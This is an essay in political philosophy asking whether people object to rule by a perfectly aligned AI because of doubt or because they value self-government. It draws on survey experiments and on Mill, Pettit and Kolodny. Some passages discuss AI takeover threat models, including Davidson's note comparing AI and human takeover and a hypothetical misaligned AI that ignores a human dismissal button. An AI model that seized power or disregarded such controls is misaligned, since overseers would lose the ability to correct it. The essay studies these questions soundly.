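In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three descriptions, of a tax office, a welfare office and bail decisions in court, all beginning with "Imagine". In some versions, humans did the work slowly and sometimes made mistakes, while in others AI did much of it better. The tax AI "can analyze the entire tax return in seconds", spots typing errors, speeds up refunds and saves money. The bail AI gives each defendant a risk score, which reduces human bias and makes decisions more consistent.

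After each description, people rated statements about their country from 1 to 7. Trust in government averaged 3.21 after the human version and 3.71 after the AI version. But people who read the AI version also agreed more that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and that "anonymous forces" made decisions affecting their lives. The average rating on this measure of lost control was 4.14 after the human version and 0.36 points higher after the AI version.

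Other versions kept the AI's benefits but added one of three problems: the state could no longer manage without the AI, citizens could hardly challenge its decisions, or nobody knew how it reached them. In these versions, the loss-of-control rating rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level for human officials. About two thirds or slightly more of the people who read them wanted the state to use less AI.

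These additions show how strongly reactions depend on what can go wrong. The beneficial AI raised the loss-of-control rating by 0.36 points, compared with 1.29 for an AI that the state couldn't do without. Wuttke and colleagues think that even the best use of AI inherently erodes people's sense of control. But the beneficial AI's shorter description didn't say that citizens could appeal or that officials could go back to doing the work themselves. Readers may have imagined that they couldn't, which could account for some or all of the 0.36-point increase. An extra version that explicitly ruled out those problems would help settle the question.

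People can also feel less in control without objecting. Ana, who values human rule for its own sake, would say that people under an AI ruler have lost control of important decisions. So would Ben, who only doubts the AI, and someone happy to hand the decisions over.

The descriptions said that the AI performed well but didn't mention its aims, and the AI handled routine work in a state that humans still governed. Wuttke and colleagues checked that people remembered which office they had read about, and 99 per cent did. In a pilot with 301 people, they also checked that readers had noticed the added problems. They didn't check whether readers believed in the benefits. One of the two statements about trust was that the government makes "quick and good decisions", so part of the rise in trust may only mean that readers noticed the AI was quick.

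AI can put people off even in a supporting role. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 people in Germany about organised public discussions of political questions. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running them, such as summarising the arguments or checking facts, with three done by humans and three by AI. The researchers varied who did the tasks but not how well they were done. When AI did the work, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower (the overall average was 3.95), and they rated the quality of the discussion 0.29 points lower.

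People who thought AI beneficial and not very risky showed little or no such reluctance. Going by the published coefficients, an otherwise average person would be equally interested in both kinds of discussion if they rated the risks of AI at about 2.3, compared with an average of 4.58. This suggests that doubts about AI explained much of the reluctance. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so some people may have rated AI as risky because they already disliked the thought of machines in politics.

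Reluctance was also weaker among people who thought an AI could have a personality, become conscious or develop a sense of morals. They may have expected it to do the job better, or felt that such a being could give them a proper hearing, which matters to many people in a political discussion whatever the outcome.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether people want to take part themselves. They had 746 people in the United States try three ways of dividing a budget between priorities for AI safety:

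- Direct discussion: the participant debated with four AI agents, each playing a different person.
- Personal agents: an AI agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf.
- Single AI: one AI interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and decided on a budget without any debate.

Everyone tried all three methods in random order and rated their satisfaction with each out of 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, personal agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

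An AI wrote the final budget every time, so a preference for human deciders can't explain these differences. The first two methods differed mainly in whether participants spoke for themselves or through an agent. Fear of being misrepresented doesn't seem to explain the gap in satisfaction, because participants generally agreed that their agents had been accurate, and their answers about accuracy explained almost none of the gap. This is some evidence that people value taking part, not only getting the policy they want.

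It isn't conclusive, because a debate may also be more enjoyable than an interview. Participants changed their own budgets slightly more in direct discussion (by 15.4 percentage points on average, against 13.9 with an agent), so they may have felt they learned more. They also cared how hard an agent pushed for their preferences. Those with less cooperative agents, which pushed harder, were more inclined to prefer agents to direct discussion. When Anthis and colleagues asked whether the procedures were fair and ethical, ratings for direct discussion and personal agents didn't reliably differ.

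Participants also weren't told that the three budgets would be equally good, so some could have been less satisfied with the single AI because they expected it to produce a worse budget. Telling everyone that all three methods lead to the same budget would test this. Anyone who still preferred to debate would have to care about something besides the result, though that might only be the enjoyment of debating.

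### An experiment to separate doubt from a settled preference

None of these researchers asked people to judge a whole government run by a perfectly aligned AI, or compared such a government with one run by an equally good human. An experiment that did both could help show whether people reject the AI because they doubt that it is perfectly aligned, because they want to govern themselves, or because it is a machine.

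Each participant would read a factual description, like the one proposed earlier, of a single ruler whom nobody can remove and who gets better results than the best elected government. Half would read about an AI ruler and half about a human one. The descriptions would otherwise be identical, and both would add that the ruler uses judgement in unusual cases.

The story would need extra sentences to account for some differences between humans and machines. Humans die, so each ruler should serve for 30 years and then be replaced by a successor who has passed the same tests. Readers might also imagine that a bad AI would kill everyone while a bad king would only be cruel, so the story should state, in the same words for both, how much harm the ruler would do if the description were false.

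The experimenter would also vary the evidence about the ruler's aims. Half of the people reading about each ruler would learn that experts are confident about those aims. The other half would learn of a test that identifies the aims of any mind, human or artificial, and has never been wrong in a million trials. Everyone would then say whether this world is better or worse than one with an ordinary elected government that gets somewhat poorer results. To check whether people believed the description, the experimenter would then ask how likely they thought the ruler was to go wrong and whether they had allowed for that chance in their answer.

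Suppose that the weaker assurance leaves 70 per cent of readers with enough doubt to reject the ruler, and the stronger one leaves 20 per cent. If doubt is the only reason to reject a ruler, these are also the rejection rates. Now suppose that half of all readers, whatever their doubts, also value self-government enough to reject any ruler of this kind. With the weaker assurance, half of the 30 per cent without decisive doubt also reject the ruler, which raises the total to 85 per cent. With the stronger assurance, the total is 60 per cent. If half of the readers instead object only to rule by a machine, the rates are 85 and 60 per cent for an AI ruler but remain 70 and 20 per cent for a human one.

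| Reasons for rejecting the ruler | AI, weaker assurance | AI, stronger assurance | Human, weaker assurance | Human, stronger assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Doubt, and half value self-government | 85% | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Doubt, and half object to rule by machines | 85% | 60% | 70% | 20% |

All these numbers are invented, and real results would probably be a mixture. But each explanation predicts a different pattern. People who value self-government will reject a perfect king as readily as a perfect AI, while people who object to machines will prefer the king.

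Suppose the stronger assurance hardly changes how many people reject the AI. If people report much less doubt in the believability check after reading about the mind-reading test, a settled preference for human deciders is the better explanation. If they report as much doubt as before, the experiment hasn't tested whether they would still reject the AI if they believed the description.

Comparing the two assurances is better than comparing people who believed the description with people who didn't, because chance decides who reads which assurance. People who already like the idea of AI government may find the description easier to believe, so the believers would be an unusual group. In the example, the stronger assurance removes the decisive doubt of 50 readers in every 100. If doubt was their only reason for rejecting AI government, all 50 change their answer. If half of them also value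 self-government, only 25 change theirs. Dividing the fall in rejections by the fall in doubt gives 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

This calculation also helps if people doubt one ruler more than the other. Readers might find a perfect human harder to believe in than a perfect machine, because they have met so many imperfect humans. More of them might then reject the king, even if they wouldn't object to a king who really was as described. The raw percentages would be misleading, but the experimenter could still work out, for each ruler, how many of the people convinced by the stronger assurance changed their answer.

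The method depends on people reporting their doubts accurately, but the students questioned about Julie and Mark stopped doing so under pressure. A better design would ask about doubt once, in neutral words, and put that question before the main judgement for a random half of participants, in case the order matters.

A small sample would be enough to detect a large effect. But if the true difference between the AI and the human ruler were only 5 percentage points, the experimenter would need about 1,600 people in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting it. That is about 6,400 people in total, slightly more than the 5,904 Hidalgo and colleagues recruited.

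Jauernig and colleagues' finding suggests one more variation. In some versions of the story, both rulers would apply written rules without exceptions, and in others both would have discretion. If people preferred the human only when the story didn't specify whether the rulers had discretion, they were probably imagining the human as more flexible, not simply favouring their own species.

Like the simpler variations on the story, this experiment couldn't distinguish people who value self-government for its own sake from people who distrust rulers who can't be removed out of habit, because both groups would reject either ruler under either assurance.

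## Does the objection to a perfectly good despot depend on the chance of abuse?

People who would reject a perfect king as readily as a perfect AI may have a good reason, or they may just be used to distrusting rulers whom nobody can remove. Political philosophers have tried to explain what that reason is, and only some of their arguments depend on the chance that the ruler will go wrong, which the thought experiment rules out.

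In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacked the saying, long common in Britain, that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He granted the good despot for the sake of argument, but noted that this was a large assumption. A king would have to be "all-seeing" to govern every district well, and he has only the same twenty-four hours a day as a labourer. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself would fit Mill's supposition better than any king.

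Mill still objects, because he thinks absolute power makes a people passive. They are passive by definition in one sense, because the ruler decides everything and they have no say in their common affairs, however good the ruler is. Mill also predicts that they will become passive psychologically, because few people think hard about questions when their thoughts will have no effect, and people who do nothing for their country stop caring about it. He expects everybody except some scholars and officials to turn to comfort and amusement. After a few generations, he thinks, the nation will decline and a stronger neighbour may conquer it.

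Mill's prediction is about people, so someone can make it without doubting the ruler. If a description of the AI's country doesn't mention whether its citizens still think about politics, Mill's prediction adds a detail that was left out. But a perfect ruler would also foresee the decline and try to prevent it, and it could certainly keep out invaders. Mill's evidence is also thin. He relies largely on a sweeping contrast of Greece and Rome with the "Oriental" peoples he believed had stagnated.

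Mill considers a despot who tries to keep his people active by allowing a free press, letting towns run their own affairs and consulting elected councils, while keeping the power to tax and the final say over laws. Mill admits that this would remove many of the evils of despotism. But eventually the majority would oppose something the despot wanted. If he gave way, he would be a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he didn't, he would have to crush the opposition or fight his people until he lost. Educating the people would bring this conflict sooner, because people who learn to think want to control their own lives.

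An AI ruler might avoid that fight by explaining its decisions so well that majorities rarely opposed it. If the citizens still came to want self-government, the question would again be whether a perfectly aligned AI would agree to rule them.

One of Mill's arguments clearly depends on the chance of abuse. He writes that the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too feeble to resist the tyranny of Tiberius. That argument doesn't apply to a ruler who stays good forever, because no tyrant would follow. But this permanence makes Mill's other complaints worse. He could excuse a temporary dictator who used absolute power to clear the way for freedom, but a permanent one would never make way for it.

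Mill also says that the restrained despot's subjects would hold their liberty "on sufferance", since he could take it back at any moment. This would be true even if they were active, well educated and well treated.

### The kindly master

Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not any modern party, have built a theory of freedom around that complaint. In an interview with Persuasion, the philosopher Philip Pettit says the Romans thought having a "boss" made you unfree, and that their example was a slave with a kind and gentle master.

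Pettit (2026) defines the idea more exactly in *Domination and Subordination*. Someone dominates you if they have the power to interfere, more or less at will, in the choices that matter most for living well in your society. They interfere if they remove one of your options, replace it, mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Suppose your employer could fire you for speaking out at election time but lets you speak. On Pettit's account, you are speaking by permission, and your employer still controls your choice. This is true even if you don't know about the power, so you could discover years later that you had been less free than you thought.

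*Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this theory to AI, points out that people can also interfere with each other without doing wrong. If I unknowingly take your favourite seat on the Metro, I upset your plans but do you no injustice.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that ordinary freedom from interference can explain what is wrong with having a kind master. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they hold that your freedom now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with you later. A kind master can lose his temper, go bankrupt, or die and leave his slaves to a cruel son. Even a 1 per cent chance of something like this each year adds up to about one in three over 40 years. So the slave is unfree even on this view, though less so if his master is less likely to turn on him.

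Pettit gives two reasons for concern. The first is the chance that someone will interfere with you, which matters more the likelier it is. The second is that someone has you in their power, which matters just as much when they are unlikely to interfere. For Pettit, an agent who can already interfere with you dominates you, but the possibility that such an agent might one day appear is only an ordinary risk, to worry about in proportion to its probability.

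### What if the chance is exactly zero?

Both sides can agree that every slave who ever lived was unfree, because every actual master had some chance of interfering. They disagree only about an imaginary master. Suppose he takes a pill that permanently removes any wish to interfere, and everyone knows that it works. On the probability view, as far as this master is concerned, the slave is now as free as if the master didn't exist. Pettit would still call the slave unfree, because the slave still has a master.

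Many people will side with Pettit, but their reaction may not be evidence about this case. They have formed their views of slavery by thinking about masters who could turn cruel. They may also doubt that the master is kind, since a truly kind man would free the slave. And slavery is wrong for many reasons, as Jake Zuehl observes in a passage that Pettit quotes, so we can't tell which one explains our horror at even a mild form of it.

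An AI ruler gives a cleaner test, because people have fewer fixed feelings about it and it is described as having no chance of abusing its power. Anyone who accepts that description and still thinks its citizens lack freedom has to agree with Pettit that power matters even without a risk of abuse. Someone who doubts the description even slightly could also think the citizens lack freedom while agreeing with Carter and Kramer.

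*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. One way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit your freedom if you regard it as consistent with your best interests. People who believed everything in the AI's description might well regard its rule that way, so this concession would leave them little to complain about.

### Can a ruler with fixed aims interfere "at will"?

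Pettit's test is to ask what would happen if the powerful agent's will turned against you. The AI's will can't turn against you, so it isn't obvious that the test applies.

A defender of AI rule might say that an AI with cruel aims would be a different agent from the one in the story. That cruel AI would be merely possible, like a gang your neighbours might form one day, and a merely possible agent dominates nobody. A republican could reply that the police and the prisons already exist and obey the AI, which lacks only the wish to misuse them. Similarly, an armed bodyguard who could never bring himself to hurt you is no more likely to shoot you than an unarmed one, but he still has the power to do it.

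I find no way to settle this by analysing the word "could".

 

The question matters less than it seems to, though, because the kindly master never interferes, while any government taxes people, restricts what they do and imprisons some of them every day, and the AI would too. It would therefore be certain to interfere with people, though never wrongfully.

As Moen describes their view, Carter and Kramer hold that you are free to do something as long as no one prevents you. A speed limit therefore takes away the same freedom whether an AI or a parliament sets it, and if all the laws are the same, the citizens are equally free. For Pettit, their freedom also depends on whether they control the laws.

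Pettit wants citizens to share control of their government equally, through elections, courts and protest. They should have enough control that when a decision goes against them, they have good reason to blame "tough luck" and not officials who dislike them or don't care about them. If the government builds a prison near your home, for example, you should have good reason to think it was just bad luck. Citizens of a perfect AI government have an even better reason to think so, even though they have no control, because the thought experiment rules out ill will. If popular control is only meant to provide this assurance, a perfect AI makes popular control unnecessary. If people should have control anyway, then control is worth something beyond the protection it gives.

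In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) takes Pettit's standard in the second way. On this reading, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor dominates its citizens if they have no effective way to contest what it does. Rost adds that people can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and they may not be able to tell if the ruler's mind is far beyond theirs. Rost thinks better institutions wouldn't solve this problem.

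### A ruler who is nobody's superior

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with slavery and caste. Kolodny (2023) holds that the basic complaint is about inferiority, and that no one should stand above or below anyone else. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) had already denied that democracy is justified by giving people what they want, amounting to self-government or offering them worthwhile civic activities.

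In Pettit's account of this view, only individual human beings can be your superiors, so ranking a person below a committee would be a category mistake. A state can still make you inferior, because the people behind the "robes and badges" decide what happens to you. If no company or official controls the AI ruler, there are no such people behind it.

Kolodny's objection therefore seems not to apply to the AI, and may even count in its favour. Under human rule, some people always have power over others. In Kolodny's view, democracy makes this tolerable partly by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions, so that you can't point to anyone with more influence than you. People would also be equal in this respect under the AI, because none of them would have any opportunity to influence decisions. Someone who objected only to ranking below other people could accept that the AI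 is perfectly aligned and prefer it to human rule.

That changes if the AI counts as somebody. An AI that talks to you, remembers you and gives you orders is more like an individual than a committee is. Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of social animals, and people might easily come to see the AI as the top of theirs. Kolodny also lists as a sign of subordination that the weaker party feels grateful when the stronger one uses its power kindly, and the AI's citizens would have a great deal to be grateful for. So whether Kolodny's objection applies depends on what sort of thing the AI is, not on the chance that it will go wrong.

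Kolodny also argues against Pettit that if the mere possibility of interference makes you unfree, nobody is ever free, even under human rule, because your fellow citizens could always band together against you. If citizens are strong enough together to restrain the state, he says, they are strong enough to dominate any one citizen. Pettit replies that a group has such a power only if its members know they have it and have some plan for using it together. Drivers, for example, jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't give them a way to attack cyclists together.

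If Pettit's reply failed, human rule would also involve domination, so avoiding domination would be no reason to prefer it to rule by the AI. Even if the reply works, it defends only a well-designed democracy in which everyone shares control. A citizen in a permanently outvoted minority may have little more control over the laws than a subject of the AI.

### Two refusals of benevolent AI rule

Two essays from 2026 reject benevolent AI rule on grounds other than, or in addition to, the danger that the AI will turn out badly. Boaz Barak's *All Watched Over* responds partly to a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that AI systems might one day hand out resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Barak compares these AIs to parents who reward and punish their children, and considers the arrangement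 close to a benevolent dictatorship.

Amodei was describing a possible economy, not a government, and he calls the ideas in the essay guesses. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he lists AI systems taking over the world and imposing their will on everyone else as one of the dangers to avoid. The passage about the economy is therefore weak evidence that he wants AIs to rule, but it raises the question of what would be wrong with a loving AI parent.

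The other essay, *The Solved World*, imagines a superintelligence that manages all of human life in complete good faith. The table sorts the main reasons in both essays by whether they would count against a perfect ruler.

| Essay | Reason | Does it count against a perfect ruler? |
|---|---|---|
| *All Watched Over* | The few owners of the largest AI systems could capture the wealth they produce | No |
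| *All Watched Over* | People have often used threats, some of them real, to justify taking away freedoms | No, it concerns how we would get there |
| *All Watched Over* | Checks and balances have served the United States better than relying on good presidents | No, if the checks are there to restrain bad ones |
| *All Watched Over* | An AI's good character is never a substitute for democracy | Yes |
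| *The Solved World* | People whose actions make no difference become passive | Only if a perfect ruler couldn't prevent it |
| *The Solved World* | People need to make choices that can really fail | Only if the AI manages their private lives |
| *The Solved World* | People would have no standing to contest the AI's decisions | Yes |
| *The Solved World* | Any freedom the AI left them would exist on its terms | Yes |

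Barak's remark about good character is the hardest to place, because the word "never" makes it sound like an objection to any AI ruler, however good, yet Barak supports it by observing that American presidents haven't all been saints or geniuses. That support would disappear if they had been and everyone could be sure that they always would be. Barak may have another reason, since the essay treats individual autonomy as something to weigh against efficiency and safety, but it explicitly leaves open whether a loving AI parent would be bad.

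*The Solved World* is clearer about what it accepts. Its objection holds even if the AI's goals are right and its values never drift. Like Pettit, it uses the example of a slave with a generous master, and it concludes that people under the AI would be captives even if they were comfortable.

Part of its argument is about people's private lives rather than political authority. It argues that people should face "the resistance of reality", meaning that their careers and relationships can fail in ways that nobody will put right for them. This objection applies to some forms of human rule and not to every form of AI rule, because a human parliament could let an AI adviser steer everyone's private life, and an AI could make all the laws while leaving careers and relationships alone.

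The essay replies that any area of life the AI chose to leave alone would be an "enclosure", because the AI would have decided how much freedom was good for people. It grants that the people inside might not feel any difference, so the objection doesn't depend on the AI failing or its citizens being unhappy. But citizens of a democracy also live under arrangements that others designed, such as constitutions written by people long dead. The important difference seems to be that they can amend a constitution. If so, this is the same as Pettit's objection that the AI's citizens couldn't change the terms on which they live.

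### A button that nobody presses

Someone who fully accepts the stipulation can still make Mill's complaint that the people have no say, Pettit's complaint about power and the complaint about standing in *The Solved World*. They can also appeal to loyalty towards fellow humans, as the philosopher Bernard Williams did. Rost mentions another objection, from the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert is entitled to be your boss.

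These objections could still be mistaken. Rost also describes Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A perfect AI would easily pass that test, although Rost notes that Raz also requires that people can judge how well the authority has done. Someone who sees government as a service could agree that the AI's citizens have no say, but ask why that is bad if they get better laws than they would have made themselves.

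Suppose two countries have the same AI, the same laws and the same results forever, but in one of them the citizens have a button that dismisses the AI if a majority votes to press it. They never press it, but because they could, humans rule that country, while the AI rules the other. On the probability view, the citizens of both countries are equally free. On Pettit's view, the button could make the difference between freedom and domination, provided that the citizens understand enough to know when to use it.

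Asking people how much they would give up for the button would not measure only how much they value control, because the button would also appeal to anyone who wanted insurance. Ana, from the earlier example, would give up as many as 40 points for it, the value she places on human rule itself. Ben, with his 5 per cent doubt, would give up as many as 53 if he thought the button would replace a catastrophe worth −1000 with ordinary human government worth 60.

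The story could remove the button's value as insurance by adding that an aligned AI would obey the button and a misaligned one would ignore it. The button would then be useless in the situation Ben is worried about, so he should pay nothing for it. Ana, who is certain that the AI is aligned, should still be willing to pay 40.

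## If people do not accept the stipulation, does the debunking argument fail?

Ana would pay 40 points for a button that gives her no protection. A supporter of AI rule may say that she has inherited a prejudice from ancestors who kept strangers out of power, so her 40 points tell us nothing about the value of human rule. This debunking argument has four steps:

1. People still prefer human rule when there is no longer any risk of the AI going wrong.
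2. The best explanation is an evolved distrust of outsiders, which people now extend to machines.
3. That distrust would make people prefer human rule whether or not human rule had final value.
4. So the preference is no evidence that human rule has final value.

Even if every step of the debunking argument is right, the belief that human rule has final value could still happen to be true. Its defenders would need some other reason to hold it.

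Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, sums up arguments of this type: you believe what you do only because you evolved to, so you aren't justified in believing it. An influential version, in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), targets realists about value, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. If natural selection shaped our values without regard to such truths, Street argues, we are like a sailor who sets out for Bermuda, lets the wind and tides carry the boat, and could get there only by luck.

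A realist could reply that evolution steered us towards the truth, because knowing what was really valuable helped our ancestors survive. Street prefers the simpler explanation that the judgement that we should help those who have helped us works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface. It prompted our ancestors to act in ways that left them more descendants, and it would have done so whether or not it was true. Step 3 applies the same reasoning to politics. Ancestors who kept strangers from leading the group may have been safer, even if governing themselves had no value apart from safety.

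### Does the argument debunk too much?

Evolution may explain many other values too. Street lists judgements that natural selection probably encouraged, and the first is that we have reason to do what promotes our survival. The case for AI rule relies on judgements like that, since its main attractions are longer lives and less suffering. If an evolutionary origin discredits Ana's preference, it seems to discredit those judgements as well, and the debunker can no longer say that the AI would govern better.

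In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) makes this objection to the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. They argued that evolution undermines moral views that favour ourselves or those close to us, but does not undermine the principle of universal benevolence. Kahane replies that if their argument works, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad. If we can defend that conviction, their argument against partiality fails.

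A debunker might say that we know suffering is bad because we feel it, whereas nobody feels the value of human rule so directly. That would be a reason to treat the two differently, but not an evolutionary reason, and Street argues that even the badness of pain doesn't support realism.

According to *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011), arguments of this kind also presuppose objectivism, which here means that human rule has or lacks value independently of what we think of it. If human rule is instead valuable because people would still care about it after careful reflection, the origin of their attitude matters much less. If you love a song because a band played it at your wedding, that explanation doesn't show that you are mistaken about the song. A debunker could still argue that people would stop caring about human rule if they knew why they cared, but that prediction may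 be false.

### How strong is the evidence for evolved distrust?

Street's examples include favouring family, returning favours and shunning people who have deliberately harmed us. Chimpanzees seem to have simpler versions of some of these, such as helping those who groomed them or shared food. But distrust of outsiders isn't among the examples, and a stranger who has done no harm is neither family nor an enemy. Street also calls the evolutionary claims speculative and warns against assuming that every human trait is an adaptation. On Street's account, we inherit only basic tendencies, and culture and reflection can take highly considered judgements, such as "Humans should hold final political authority", a long way from them.

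There is better evidence that people take sides. In experiments in the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues found that people gave more money to members of their own group, even when a coin toss had decided the groups. This shows favouritism more than distrust, and it doesn't show that either one evolved. It also suggests that who counts as an insider can change easily, so an AI that had served a country well for decades might come to count as one.

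Our ancestors never met a thinking machine, so step 2 also needs evidence that people react to machines as they do to outsiders. The experiments on AI decision-makers give mixed support. People who thought an AI could have a personality were less reluctant to let it help run political discussions, which fits the idea that they saw it as less of a stranger. But resistance to medical AI went away when researchers described the care as personalised, and people choosing between a human and an algorithm preferred the human because a human could make exceptions. These people seem to have had specific worries about how the AI would do the job, which a general distrust of outsiders wouldn't explain.

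The experiment that compares a perfect AI with a perfect human ruler could add a foreign ruler to test the explanation that people distrust outsiders. If that explanation is right, people should accept a fellow citizen more readily than either the foreigner or the AI.

### When the risk never went away

For Ben, the argument fails at step 1. His 5 per cent doubt meant he was still weighing the risk, which completely explains his answer, so there is no attachment to human rule for evolution to explain.

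The debunking argument can still work against some people who doubt the stipulation. Suppose Ana had the same 5 per cent doubt. She would choose human rule by 100 to 35.5, but without the doubt she would still choose it by 100 to 90. The debunker can ignore her doubt and ask where her extra 40 points come from. Cleo gives human rule only 20 extra points and has a 2 per cent doubt. She chooses human rule by 80 to 68.2, but without the doubt she would choose the AI by 90 to 80. The debunker could question her attachment to human rule, but it isn't strong enough to produce her answer on its own. So when someone doubts the story, we need to know whether they would answer differently without the doubt.

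Defenders of human rule can't rely on doubters' answers either, and a little arithmetic shows how much evidence they lose.

In a hypothetical population of 200 people, 100 value human rule enough to choose it over a perfect AI. The other 100 care only about results, but 85 of them also choose human rule because they doubt that the AI is perfect. So 185 people choose human rule, and 100 of them value it for its own sake. Learning that someone chose human rule therefore raises the probability that they value it for its own sake from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent. If everyone had accepted the stipulation, and only 5 people in the second group had chosen human rule by mistake, the probability would have risen to 95 per cent.

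Even then we would have learned only what people value, and they could be wrong to value it. We don't learn even that much from Ben's answer. Because he doubts the stipulation, he isn't guilty of the prejudice in step 2, but his answer also isn't evidence that human rule has final value.

### Can intuitions detect danger?

Ben's unease might still deserve some respect because it may come from experience. Many psychologists have traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic reactions. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, contrasts this view with research suggesting that our feelings come from a flexible learning system. Such a system could learn patterns that a person can't put into words, as when an experienced nurse feels that something is wrong with a patient before knowing what. Unease about a ruler whom nobody can remove might likewise reflect what people have learned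 about unchecked power.

Like the rule of thumb about such rulers, this learned sensitivity to risk can mislead people when the risk is gone. People who step onto a stopped escalator often lurch, even though they can see that it isn't moving, because they have learned to brace for moving ones. The lurch comes from a good habit, but it isn't evidence that the escalator is moving.

People's experience may also be the wrong kind. Nobody has lived under an AI government, so people's feelings about one must come from human politicians, unreliable software and perhaps films about dangerous robots. Even a system that learns well can't learn much about AI government from films. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton and others, accepts that our intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning, but denies that this entitles philosophers to rely on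 them in arguments without giving reasons to trust them.

We would need reason to think the unease in the stipulated case responds to something that remains once the risk is gone before we could trust it. There may be such a reason. Most people have had someone else make a good decision for them, such as a parent who chose the right school without asking. If this taught them that being left out is bad even when the decision is good, the lesson would apply to a perfect AI ruler. But they may have learned that being left out is bad from the times when the parent chose badly. The variation that exposed Ben's doubt, in which misaligned AI rule is no worse than human rule, would help here too. If people stop feeling uneasy in that version, they were probably sensing danger.

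### What if the doubt is itself a prejudice?

A debunker can accept that Ben doubts the AI and ask why he does. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that we make unreasonably high demands of machines, tolerating enormous risks from other people but almost none from machines. Patients prefer a human's diagnosis even when told that the computer is more effective. Lawyers hesitate to let computers search for evidence, even where computers have proved more accurate. In the 1950s, Paul Meehl campaigned for doctors to use statistical predictions, which repeatedly did better than their own judgement, but Woods writes that doctors still favour their intuitions seventy years later.

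Prejudice of this kind could change Ben's answer. Suppose the evidence justifies only a 1 per cent doubt, but his dislike of machines has raised it to 5 per cent. With a 1 per cent doubt, he would value AI rule at 79.1 and choose it over human rule, which he values at 60.

But even then, Ben hasn't judged the AI in the story. The debunker has shown that he made a factual mistake about how dangerous machines are. The original argument was meant to discredit a judgement about the value of human rule, and Ben never made one. Correcting his estimate might persuade him to vote for the AI, but it wouldn't help answer whether human rule has final value.

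Woods's evidence also does not establish the cause named in step 2. Woods considers seven explanations for the bias, including disgust, anxiety about jobs and overconfidence in human decisions. Of the seven, fear of the unknown is the closest to a distrust of outsiders. Most of Woods's examples involve tasks where someone has counted the errors, so a patient who ignores a computer's better record is ignoring evidence. People who distrust an AI government are not ignoring evidence of this kind, because no AI government has a record.

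An evolved distrust could be partly right about danger. Street's explanation works for values because a judgement about value could help our ancestors whether or not it was true. But ancestors who wrongly thought a stranger harmless might not have survived the mistake. So their distrust might give us some evidence about which strangers are dangerous, but none about whether self-government is good in itself. We have no reason to expect it to be accurate about machines, though.

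Prejudice can also make people doubt too little. Woods acknowledges that we sometimes rely too heavily on machines, including ones we distrusted at first. So a debunker who checks where Ben's doubt comes from should also check why others believed the story so easily.

### Doubting the AI but trusting the humans

Ben might also be applying his doubts unevenly. He allows for a 5 per cent chance that AI rule turns into a catastrophe, but assumes that human rule will stay worth 60. Human governments can also go catastrophically wrong, and advanced AI may give a small group of people new ways to seize power.

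*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, compares two such disasters, one in which an AI seizes power and one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize it. Davidson leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AIs for being honest and kind, and can monitor them far more closely. Davidson also expects a human usurper to be more prone to sadism and revenge, and more likely to make enormous mistakes.

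The comparison has to be between the humans and AIs that would actually seize power, and both look worse than humans and AIs in general. People willing to take over a country are probably less kind than average. If an AI takes over, its developers failed to make it accept human control, so they may also have failed to give it good values. Davidson is also much less certain about the values of future AIs than about human ones. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward getting things done more than kindness, and such a system might use its power for something almost worthless to humans.

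Davidson's note gives Ben a reason to count a risk under human rule too, though it doesn't directly discuss a well-aligned AI ruler or compare AI rule with a working democracy. Suppose a permanent human tyranny would be as bad as misaligned AI rule, at −1000. Ben values AI rule at 35.5 after allowing for his doubt. If he thinks human rule has more than about a 2.3 per cent chance of ending in such a tyranny, its value is below 35.5 and he should choose the AI. If the tyranny would be worth only −300, the chance would have to be above 6.8 per cent.

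Ben may have good reason to doubt the AI more. Human tyrants have always died, and their subjects have sometimes overthrown them, whereas a misaligned AI might rule forever. But tyrants who used AI to enforce their rule might be just as hard to remove, so Ben can't assume that human rule would recover from every disaster.

When Ben votes, he should count the risks of both human and AI government. He should ignore those risks when he compares the two worlds in the story, because it describes a decent human government and a well-aligned AI.

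### Is the doubt reasonable today?

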